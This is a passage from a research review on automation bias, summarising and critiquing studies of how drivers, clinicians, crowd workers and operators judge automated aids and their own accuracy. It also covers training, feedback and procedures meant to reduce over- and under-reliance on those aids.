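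On another drive, rain repeatedly blocked the radar, so the cruise control lost track of the car ahead and could speed up. The shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier, and froze whenever the radar lost the car. The display brought no clear benefit on this drive. Drivers tended not to use the cruise control in the rain, so they experienced few failures. Seppelt and Lee also thought that the fading made the freezing, which was the real sign of a failure, harder to notice.

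So the display helped when the car ahead braked, which drivers could also see through the windscreen. It was not shown to help with the radar failures, which had no such visible sign and for which drivers most needed a display.

The display did not seem to distract drivers, who also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants. In the rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for the others, and were no less accurate. But the cruise control could fail 44 times in each 20-minute drive, and drivers who experience a failure once a year might pay much less attention to the shape.

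### Warnings that a limit is approaching

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display of a system's limits over a longer period. In three weekly sessions, 40 participants aged 39 to 65 drove a simulated car with automatic steering and speed control. The automation sometimes stopped working in sharp bends, fog or traffic jams, or where the lane markings had worn away.

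One group had a basic display that showed only what was switched on. The other group also saw a yellow cloud as the automation approached a limit and a larger red cloud when it was about to reach that limit. A message gave the cause and the action the driver should take, and sounds and vibrations in the steering wheel signalled when the driver had to take over.

Drivers who saw the extra information understood some of the system's limits better than the other group. On a scale where 10 means a fully correct answer, they scored 6.2 on whether the automation could handle every bend, compared with 4.3 for the other group. On whether the cruise control could always brake enough for a slower vehicle, they scored 3.8, compared with 2.0. Even the drivers with the extra information leaned towards the wrong answer about braking on average, and they had all read about this limit before they started.

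Driving improved in only one of the four situations, fog. There, drivers with the extra information stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane after the automation stopped, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. In bends, the informed drivers knew more about the limit but drove no better. Evidently, a driver who knows that the automation will stop working in a sharp bend won't necessarily steer well when it does.

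Their trust in the automation also rose more than the other group's, and they rated the task as more demanding. Monsaingeon and colleagues regard the increase in trust as a benefit, but the experiment did not test whether the new level was appropriate. The extra information could have reassured drivers without making them much safer. Drivers received the cloud, messages, sounds and vibrations together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused these effects. Nissan helped to fund the first driving experiment, and Renault helped to fund the second.

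Any limit display will leave out the limits that designers don't know about or that the system cannot detect. Skraaning's (2024) talk *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* includes automation that cannot detect its own limits in a list of problems. If drivers get used to seeing a yellow cloud before every failure, they may take its absence to mean that all is well and make the omission errors that a missed alarm causes.

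### Whether operators learn from the display

A display can be useful even if it teaches drivers nothing, as a fuel gauge is. But drivers change cars and displays break, so it also matters whether drivers still know the system's limits without one.

Drivers do not seem to learn enough about a system's limits from everyday use with ordinary displays. The participants in a simulator study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, were early adopters of adaptive cruise control, but only two of them understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. A mode display would have shown them that the system was on, and it would have shown the same thing as the car approached a stationary lorry.

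Drivers might learn more from limit displays, because these link a situation on the road with what the automation can do. Neither driving experiment tested this by switching the display off and having people drive without it. Drivers in the 2023 experiment did answer the questions about limits after driving, so they remembered something for at least a short time. The group with extra information already had an advantage after the first drive, and that advantage did not clearly grow over the three sessions. Both groups answered the same questions each time, so some of their later knowledge may have come from the questionnaire.

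The time drivers have to read the message may matter. The messages appeared for about 20 seconds before bends and eight seconds before traffic jams, but for only three seconds before fog and missing lane markings. Knowledge was better only for bends and traffic jams. The situations also differed in other ways, but three seconds is little time to read an explanation while driving. A car could show the explanation again once it has parked, when the driver has time to think about what happened.

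A display's effect may also depend on what people have to do with the information. A shape that drivers have to relate to the road ahead is like the map without turn arrows in the navigation experiment described earlier, and a message to take over is more like the arrows. If the comparison holds, drivers would learn more from the shape, but the message might work better in an emergency.

To find out what drivers learn from a limit display, researchers could have one group practise with it and another without it, then test both groups without it a few weeks later. The test would need to include a limit the display had never shown. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether drivers had learned to look for limits or had only memorised the ones on the screen.

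## How well do operators know their own abilities and biases?

An operator who knows exactly how reliable an aid is can still misuse it if they misjudge their own reliability. Suppose an aid is right in 80% of cases, and an operator working alone is right in 70% but believes the figure is 85%. The operator will overrule the aid whenever they disagree with it, so their accuracy will stay at 70%, ten points below what they would get by always following the aid.

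Experience doesn't make it obvious to operators that they are wrong to keep overruling a more accurate aid. Consider an aid that is right in 80% of cases and an operator who is right in 70%. If each case has two possible answers and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 38 of every 100 cases. The aid will be right in 24 of these (0.8 × 0.3) and the operator in 14 (0.2 × 0.7). The aid is therefore right in about 63% of disagreements, but an operator who remembers the 14 successes better than the 24 failures will keep overruling it.

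Too little confidence can reduce accuracy just as much. An operator who is right in 90% of cases but believes the figure is 75% will follow the same aid and also lose ten percentage points.

To learn their own accuracy, operators have to settle on an answer before they see the aid's, and later find out whether their own was right. As with the colonoscopists' unaided examinations, a few dozen cases give only a rough estimate. After 36 cases, an operator who is right 70% of the time could get an estimate 15 points too high or too low.

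### Calibration bias and metacognitive sensitivity

Metacognition is a person's judgement of their own knowledge and performance. Psychologists often measure it by asking people how confident they are in each answer. These ratings can be accurate in one way but not in another.

Calibration bias is a person's mean confidence minus their accuracy. Someone who is 85% confident on average and right 70% of the time has a bias of 15 percentage points. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings contain no information about which answers are right, and an AUC of 1 means they separate right from wrong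 answers perfectly.

Two hypothetical operators, Ada and Ben, are each right in 70 of 100 cases. Ada says she is 70% confident every time. Ben says he is 95% confident in 60 cases and gets 57 of them right. He says he is 85% confident in the other 40 but gets only 13 right.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration bias | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ada | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Ben | 91% | 70% | 21 points | 0.86 |

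Ada knows how good she is overall but can't tell which of her answers are wrong. Ben is badly overconfident, but he is less confident when he is likely to be wrong.

Suppose both of them now get an aid that is right 80% of the time, including in the cases Ben finds hard. Ada does best by following it every time, which gets her 80 right. Ben could get 89 right (57 + 32) by keeping his own answer when he feels 95% confident and following the aid otherwise. But if he takes his ratings literally, he will think he is better than the aid even in the hard cases, never follow it, and get 70 right.

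Removing his bias would not be enough to get him to 89 right. If he took 21 points off every rating, his mean confidence would match his accuracy, but his ratings would become 74% and 64%. Both are below 80%, so he would follow the aid every time and get 80 right. To do better, he has to learn how often he is right at each rating. He is right about 95% of the time when he says "95%", but only about one time in three when he says "85%".

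### Self-confidence and reliance on an aid

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overestimate themselves make less use of an AI's advice. They gave 249 crowd workers six difficult logic questions with four options each. For each question, the workers chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then switch. The AI was right on four of the six. Afterwards, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

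| Worker's estimate of their score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Final answers correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

The workers who overestimated their scores would have got 67% right by always following the AI. The way the researchers formed the groups makes it hard to tell whether these workers are like the operator who wrongly believes they are right 85% of the time. If two workers both guess that they got four right, one who actually got three counts as overestimating and one who got five counts as underestimating. The overestimating group would therefore have lower scores even if everyone judged themselves equally well.

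The difference in switching has a similar problem. The AI was better than most workers, so ignoring it tended to lower a worker's score, which could turn an accurate estimate into an overestimate. The experiment therefore can't show that overestimating oneself causes people to reject advice.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) avoided part of this problem by asking for people's confidence before they saw any advice. In the first study, 94 US crowd workers used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 20 cases, they chose an answer, rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases.

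The researchers measured calibration using expected calibration error. They grouped each person's answers by confidence, took the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Too much confidence and too little both add to this error, whereas they can cancel out in calibration bias. People with a larger calibration error tended to make more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34).

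Ma and colleagues explain this by looking at single decisions. A person who is unsure of a correct answer may give it up for the AI's wrong one, while overconfidence in a wrong answer may lead someone to reject the AI's correct one. An operator who seems to trust the AI too much may therefore have too little confidence in their own judgment, in which case a lesson about the AI's faults would help little.

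But the correlations may have a simpler explanation. People who are bad at predicting incomes will probably be more miscalibrated and also make more wrong decisions, whatever they think of the AI. A later experiment with 117 crowd workers came closer to testing the cause. About half of them first got feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. This group then made fewer wrong decisions than the others when the AI was right, but not reliably fewer when it was wrong.

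Even this doesn't show that better calibration improved how workers used the AI's advice. The feedback included the correct answers to practice cases, and the workers who got it were already more accurate before they saw the AI's answers, so much of the benefit may have come from learning the task. When they initially disagreed with the AI, which is when reliance matters, their final decisions were not reliably better.

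### Judging work done with AI

People who work with an aid also have to judge a result that is only partly their own. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied this with 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. In the second of two experiments, 245 people recruited online had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question, and 207 worked without AI. The researchers promised participants extra money for accurately estimating their own scores.

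| | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 0.62 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 0.61 |

Using ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four questions. Their confidence in individual answers was also about equally uninformative. The groups may not be perfectly comparable, because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

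Fernandes and colleagues had all 246 participants in their first experiment use ChatGPT, and compared them with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an older study. The AI users showed about twice the bias. The difference disappeared when the researchers recruited their own comparison group, so their results are weak evidence that AI makes people worse judges of themselves.

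In the first experiment, participants seem to have overestimated their results because they overrated both themselves and the AI, and the AI by more. Afterwards, they thought on average that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, but it averaged 13.7. They thought they would have got 11.6 right without it, while the people in the older study averaged 9.5. An operator could similarly misjudge their own results mainly because they misjudge the system that helped produce them.

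Knowing more about AI did not seem to help people judge their own scores. In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of about 0.2). But people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their technical knowledge.

The Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, was weaker among people who used AI. Some researchers regard the effect as largely a statistical artefact, because people with low scores include those who were unlucky. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from random error in people's estimates, and found the effect only among people who worked without AI. That could simply be because ChatGPT made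 people's scores more alike, which left less difference in skill to misjudge.

People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study with 704 participants, people underestimated their scores on a six-question test by between half a question and one question on average, with no reliable difference between those who had used AI and those who had not. Their confidence was also more informative than in the law school questions, with an AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI alone. An employer therefore can't assume that its operators are overconfident and would have to measure their confidence on the task they do.

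### The bias blind spot

In 2002, psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. A controller might say, "My colleagues accept the system's plans too easily, but I accept a plan only after thinking it through," and most of those colleagues might say the same.

One likely reason is that people judge themselves and others by different evidence. They can see a colleague approve 50 plans in a row, but when they consider their own approvals, they remember why they gave them. People usually don't notice a bias while it affects them, so an operator who looks for one in their own thinking will find only reasons that seem good. In Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, described earlier, most of the analysts used the AI agent's arguments, but few said that an argument had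 come from it.

Ma and colleagues found something similar with confidence. In an experiment without AI, 241 crowd workers predicted incomes and rated their confidence, some with help judging how confident to be and others without. The workers without help had the largest calibration errors, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than workers in two of the three groups with help did. Being asked to question their confidence may have made the other workers better calibrated but less sure that they were. If so, an operator's belief that they are well calibrated is weak evidence that they are.

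People can also misjudge whether a system is helping them. Fernandes and colleagues cite several experiments in which people overestimated the benefit of an AI system, even when it was a sham that gave no help.

The blind spot could help explain why general warnings have so little effect. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, students could have agreed with the warning to double-check the alerts but thought it applied to less careful people. The researchers didn't ask them about this. The original research on the blind spot concerned everyday judgements about people, so it is still only a plausible guess that the blind spot affects how operators supervise automation. Researchers could test this directly by asking operators to estimate how often they and their colleagues follow wrong advice, then comparing both estimates with records.

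### Does expertise protect operators?

Most of these participants were crowd workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals who know the work well have an advantage, because they can notice when a recommendation doesn't fit the case. They may also be more confident, but that helps only if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Ma and colleagues cite research by Miller and colleagues that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions.

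Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, tested 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany between November 2023 and January 2024. The clinicians judged from photographs whether chronic wounds showed maceration, a complication in which moisture softens the skin at the wound's edge. They judged six photographs without help and then six with an AI's recommendation. Three of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had not told the clinicians that this could happen.

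Clinicians without certified training in wound care agreed with 46% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 29% for clinicians who had it. (The researchers counted "not sure" as half an agreement.) The gap was still 12.5 percentage points after they adjusted for profession, age, gender, how useful people found the system, and how well they had judged the first six photographs. Clinicians who had done better on those photographs agreed with fewer wrong recommendations, while those who found the system more useful agreed with more of them.

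However, clinicians can agree with a wrong recommendation for reasons other than automation bias. A clinician who would misread a photograph unaided will also agree with an AI that makes the same mistake. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed between the two main answers would agree with half of its wrong recommendations. The certified clinicians may therefore just have been better at recognising maceration, and six photographs are too few to adjust for this precisely. Isolating the AI's influence would have required the clinicians to judge the same photographs before and after seeing its recommendation.

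Two other medical experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. Kücking and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bond and colleagues in which wrong automated diagnoses of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) made both experts and non-experts less accurate, though the experts were less susceptible. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave wrong AI suggestions to radiologists of three experience levels who were reading mammograms. All three groups became less accurate, though the most experienced group's accuracy fell the least.

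Kücking and colleagues point out that non-specialists, who could benefit most from an aid, are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong. Some of this reliance is reasonable. If a nurse is right in 60% of cases and an aid in 90%, the nurse should usually follow the aid. The nurse will then follow most of its mistakes too, but will still make far fewer errors than without it. In the wound experiment, following the AI was a bad strategy because it was wrong half the time, but the clinicians could not have known that in advance.

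None of these medical experiments shows whether the experts knew how susceptible they were to wrong recommendations. In Kücking and colleagues' study, physicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than nurses did, after adjustment. The researchers suggest this is because physicians may doubt their own diagnoses less, but they did not measure anyone's confidence. To find out whether clinicians know how susceptible they are, researchers could ask them beforehand how many wrong recommendations they expect to accept.

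### Rejecting good advice

The wound experiment's measure also covers only whether clinicians agree with wrong recommendations, not whether they reject correct ones. A clinician who rejected every recommendation would never agree with a wrong one, but would lose the benefit of the correct ones.

Experts may be especially prone to this. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju cite a study by Logg and colleagues in which experts tended to discount an algorithm's advice more than lay people did. They also cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues that used a game about sharing a restaurant bill. People who considered themselves very familiar with the task said they trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less. So experienced staff could tell an employer that they trust a system even if they rarely use its advice.

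Seeing a system fail can also make people reject it. Several experiments have found "algorithm aversion", in which people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistakes. But Logg and colleagues found that lay people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect the researchers called "algorithm appreciation". Later studies suggest that people's response depends partly on the task, and that they favor algorithms more for tasks they regard as objective.

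Whether rejecting an aid's advice is an error depends on how accurate the operator is compared with the aid. If the aid is right in 85% of cases, a junior doctor who is right in 75% loses ten percentage points of accuracy by always overruling it when they disagree, while a specialist who is right in 90% gains five. If a new version of the aid is right in 95%, always overruling it becomes a mistake for the specialist too. But with two possible answers and independent errors, the specialist would still be right in about a third of their disagreements with it, often enough to feel that overruling the aid was worthwhile.

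## Can training or feedback reduce operators' own biases?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That would include the easiest remedy, which is to tell operators about the bias and ask them to check the system's advice. The review also reported that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

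How far that conclusion reaches depends on the kinds of training that researchers had tried.

### Teaching people about automation bias

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested three remedies on 144 university students: special training, a prompt to verify and a second crew member. Skitka's final report to NASA gives the details. On simulated flights, the students kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed buttons as the aircraft passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. An automated aid announced most events and indicated which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

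The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to check them. A third group also had to check, and the researchers taught them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid both.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---:|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with an explanation of the bias | 2.59 |

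The explanation group followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than the group told only that they could check. Skitka also reports that the explanation group did reliably better than the "must check" group. But that gap was smaller, and scores within each group varied so much that it could easily be chance, so it is unclear how much the explanation added to the order to check.

None of the training reduced omission errors. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. A wrong instruction gives people a moment to remember the warning and look at a gauge, but nothing reminds them to look when the aid is silent, so they would have to pay attention all the time.

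The events were not hard to see. In another experiment in the same report, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 out of six such events, while students with an aid missed 2.44 of the same six when the aid did not point them out. The students with the aid thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. People can evidently underestimate a system and still not check it, so training that only lowers their trust may not help much.

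The other two remedies had no effect on either kind of error. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, but they did not follow fewer wrong instructions than the other half. A prompt that appears every time doesn't show which instructions are wrong, and people may soon stop noticing it.

The second crew member helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems. Sharing responsibility for a task can make each person try less hard. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

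These experiments tested only part of what training can include. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) lists psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's four proposed ways to reduce a bias (1982): warning people about it, teaching them which way it pushes their judgement, giving them feedback, and coaching them extensively. The students in the crew experiment got the first two in a short briefing. The training did not show them which wrong instructions they had followed or let them practise until they followed fewer. It also did not include staged failures, which reduced some errors in the AutoCAMS experiments.

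### AI-literacy training for physicians

A longer course might work better than a briefing. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

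Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The recommendations were free of errors for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

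| | Error-free advice | Advice with three errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages cover all six patients, but only three of the recommendations contained errors. If the errors harmed only those three cases, scores on them fell by about twice as much as the table shows. The physicians did not accept every error, though. If each error had concerned the main diagnosis and every physician had adopted it, at most half of the top diagnoses could have been correct.

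The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bias. It can't show whether the training helped, hurt or made no difference, because all 44 had taken the course.

The difference also mixes two effects, because physicians with the flawed recommendations received some wrong advice and also lacked the correct advice that the other group had for the same patients. A physician who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have had to diagnose those patients unaided. Measuring automation bias alone would require a third group with no advice.

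In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on training by adding information to the advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six patients, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each patient, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families.

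The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike the word "Verify", the traffic light could differ between good and bad advice, so it did some of the checking for the physicians. Their higher scores therefore do not mean that they became less biased. The researchers had planted the errors, and other models may catch a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. A green light on a mistake that the models share would make that mistake more convincing.

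Courses that combine teaching with practice are still new. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. It notes that few empirical studies have evaluated automation bias at that stage of medical training.

### Games with personal feedback

Training looks more promising in research on other biases. In two experiments, each covering three biases, Morewedge and colleagues (*Debiasing Decisions*, 2015) compared an instructional video with a computer game that let people practise and gave them personal feedback on their biases.

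The first covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character when their circumstances matter more). The second covered anchoring (staying too close to the first number one sees), projection (assuming that others think as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it seems). City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making* summarises how far each kind of training reduced the biases:

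| | Immediately | At least two months later |
|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 25% | 19% |

The game had a larger effect than the video in both experiments, and much of that effect lasted. People also improved on kinds of problems the training had not covered. Sellier and colleagues attribute the large effects to personal feedback and practice, the two things missing from the crew experiment. But a game differs from a video in other ways, such as how well it holds people's attention, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

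People who have just had a lesson on biases may be watching for trick questions, so Sellier and colleagues tested whether the training affects a decision when nothing reminds people of it. They gave one of the games, aimed at confirmation bias, to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students also solved a business case in one of their courses, without knowing that it was part of the research. Training dates varied, so some students played the game before the case and others after it.

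The case was modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launching in cold weather. The students had to decide whether to enter a race, and the tempting choice was to enter. Trained students were less likely to choose to race, by 19% according to the abstract on the journal's website and by 29% according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*. They also wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing. The effect was as strong when the training and the case were at least 43 days apart as when they were about 11 days apart.

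This was a classroom exercise, and it grouped people by timetable rather than at random, which makes the evidence weaker. But it shows that one training session can change a decision weeks later.

Neither study involved an automated aid, so any benefit for automation bias is a guess. A benefit is most plausible for commission errors, because operators may try to confirm an aid's diagnosis as if it were their own belief. The three AutoCAMS students who misreported the nitrogen flow may have done this, and training to ask "what would I see if this were wrong?" might have helped them. Similarly, clinicians could anchor their own estimates on an aid's risk score.

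Such training seems less likely to prevent omission errors, because the operator may have no particular belief to test when the aid is silent. Students in the business case also had only one decision to think about, while a controller may make hundreds of routine ones in a shift.

The training could also make operators give up correct answers more readily when an aid disagrees, because it may leave them less sure of their own judgement. The trained students were less confident in their choice than the untrained ones, although they chose better. A test would need to train one group of operators with a simulated aid and show them which wrong advice they had followed. A few weeks later, it would need to compare them with another group, counting both the wrong advice they accept and the correct advice they reject.

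### Showing operators their own decisions

Mirroring gives each operator feedback based on a record of their real work, so it does not rely on introspection, which the bias blind spot makes unreliable.

Mosier and colleagues reported that airline pilots who described their decisions after a simulated flight tended to "remember" instrument readings that they had expected to see but that had not appeared. A debriefing that relies on the pilot's memory could therefore miss the error it is meant to find.

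A useful mirror has to separate good decisions from bad ones. Imagine a clinician who accepted 190 of an aid's last 200 recommendations. That sounds uncritical, but the aid may have been right in 180 of the 200 cases. The figures become informative when the hospital has found out which recommendations were correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct recommendations (180) | 176 | 4 |
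| Wrong recommendations (20) | 14 | 6 |

This clinician rejects hardly any good advice but accepts 70% of the bad advice. Even after 200 cases, the 70% figure is imprecise because only 20 of the recommendations were wrong, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. If the aid were more reliable, collecting enough errors would take years of normal work. A hospital could plant wrong recommendations, or it could show the clinician a pattern that takes fewer outcomes to measure, such as how long they look at a scan before accepting the aid's answer at the start and at the end of a shift.

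Data on operators' decision patterns is easier to collect if it leaves out how the decisions turned out, but it is also easier to misread. A railway dispatcher who gives priority to express trains in 45 of 50 conflicts might have a habit worth questioning, or might work on a line where expresses usually should go first. Feedback can show the dispatcher this pattern, but someone still has to decide whether it is a bias.

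The dispatcher also has to accept that the pattern is theirs. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that people noticed more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in those decisions themselves, even when the two sets were identical. People were also more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them.

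That suggests a way to show dispatchers their own biases. An aid could learn a dispatcher's habits, show the dispatcher decisions by "a model trained on your work", and ask what is wrong with them. The dispatcher might criticise a habit in the model's decisions that they would defend in a personal review.

But the experiments concerned biases such as those about race, gender and age, which people have strong reasons not to see in themselves. Dispatchers may feel less need to deny that they favour express trains, so the algorithm might make less difference. It is also easier to criticise an algorithm than to change your own behaviour, and people could conclude that the algorithm had learned badly. Whether mirroring changes how operators supervise an automated system remains to be tested.

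### Cognitive Shadow

A tool called Cognitive Shadow already models how individual experts decide. It uses supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026, *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*). Here, the answers are the expert's own decisions.

For a naval officer who judges whether ships are a threat, the process would be:

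1. The tool records the features of each ship, such as whether its identification signal is on, together with the officer's decision.
2. It fits a model that predicts the decision from the features. Researchers call this policy capturing.
3. When a new ship appears, the model predicts what the officer would normally decide. The tool can show this as a recommendation in advance, or wait and give feedback if the officer decides otherwise.
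4. The officer's response becomes another example, and the tool adjusts the model.

The idea behind this is judgmental bootstrapping, in which a model of a person's past decisions supports their later ones. People apply their own rules unevenly when they get tired or distracted, whereas the model applies them the same way every time. A second model, added to Cognitive Shadow more recently, learns in which situations the first tends to be wrong, so the tool can estimate its own reliability.

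A model that flags departures from an officer's usual policy can flag correct decisions and miss errors. In Schulze and colleagues' simulation, each ship has seven features that can look suspicious. Ships with up to two suspicious features are friendly, those with three or four are uncertain, and those with five or more are suspect. If an officer saw 100 ships with five suspicious features and wrongly called 70 of them uncertain, the model would learn that this officer calls such ships uncertain. It would then flag the 30 correct decisions and none of the 70 errors.

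With ships that have two suspicious features, the same officer might be right 95 times out of 100, and the tool would flag exactly the five errors. It therefore helps with occasional lapses but can reinforce a consistent bias. To reveal the bias, someone would have to compare the officer's policy with the official rule, later outcomes or other experts' policies.

Schulze and colleagues have so far tested people on the simulation without the tool. They recruited 39 participants at Université Laval in Canada and excluded four as low outliers. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining 35 were students. After a training round, participants completed three 12-minute scenarios with 30 ships each. The ships' features changed twice in each scenario, so participants had to keep checking them.

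They classified about 81% of the ships correctly. When they were wrong, they usually underestimated the threat. In the three main scenarios, they recognised 96% to 97% of friendly ships but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they called a ship suspect, they were right at least 93% of the time.

Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy: people avoid calling a ship suspect without strong evidence. A simpler explanation may be that participants overlook some suspicious features and so count too few, while counting features that aren't there is probably less common. Incomplete checking would then push answers towards "friendly" even if participants had no preference for that answer. The two explanations call for different feedback, because an overly cautious participant needs to change their threshold, while one who misses features needs to check them all.

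Participants were also mildly overconfident about how well they understood the situation. Their confidence in their answers to true-or-false questions about each scenario exceeded their accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. They separately rated their confidence in their threat classifications, at 74 out of 100 on average.

In the next phase, the tool will recommend a classification as soon as a participant selects a ship. A later phase will also show the tool's confidence in its recommendation. Both phases test a decision aid, and showing the recommendation first could itself cause automation bias. A model trained on people's decisions will also repeat mistakes that most of them make about a certain kind of ship, though it could correct mistakes that only a minority make.

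### Changing the procedure

Operators may not need to understand their biases if their work procedure makes the biases less harmful. For instance, the procedure could have operators record their own decision before they see the AI system's. A radiologist could mark a scan as normal or suspicious before the program's marks appear.

The potential benefit is large when people know the task well but the advice misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports figures from Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated images with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. If the images were about equally difficult, most of the radiologists would probably have recorded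 the right answer on their own, and the wrong suggestion would then have contradicted it.

When operators decide independently, their agreement with the aid is also evidence that the answer is right. The operator described earlier, who was right in 70% of cases and had an aid that was right in 80%, would agree with it in 62 of 100 cases. Both would be right in 56 of those, so an agreed answer would be right about 90% of the time. The other 38 cases are worth rechecking. The aid would be right in 63% of them, so the operator gains if rechecking produces the right answer more often than that. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the operator sees the advice first and goes along with it.

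People and AI systems often find the same cases difficult, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Committing to an answer doesn't stop people from giving it up, as analysts in Anthropic's trial often did. Operators can also defend their first answer against an aid that is better than they are.

Deciding before seeing the aid's advice suits work that comes in separate cases, such as scans or prescriptions. It is hard to apply when an operator watches a process for hours and has no obvious moment to decide that nothing is wrong. It also takes time, so an employer who bought the aid to save time may not accept it.

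Researchers call such procedures cognitive forcing because they interrupt a quick decision and make people think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions, in which people had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, ask for the advice if they wanted it, or wait for it. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often with these procedures than with ordinary explanations, but they still sometimes followed it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, as with the explanation-only design in the meal experiments.

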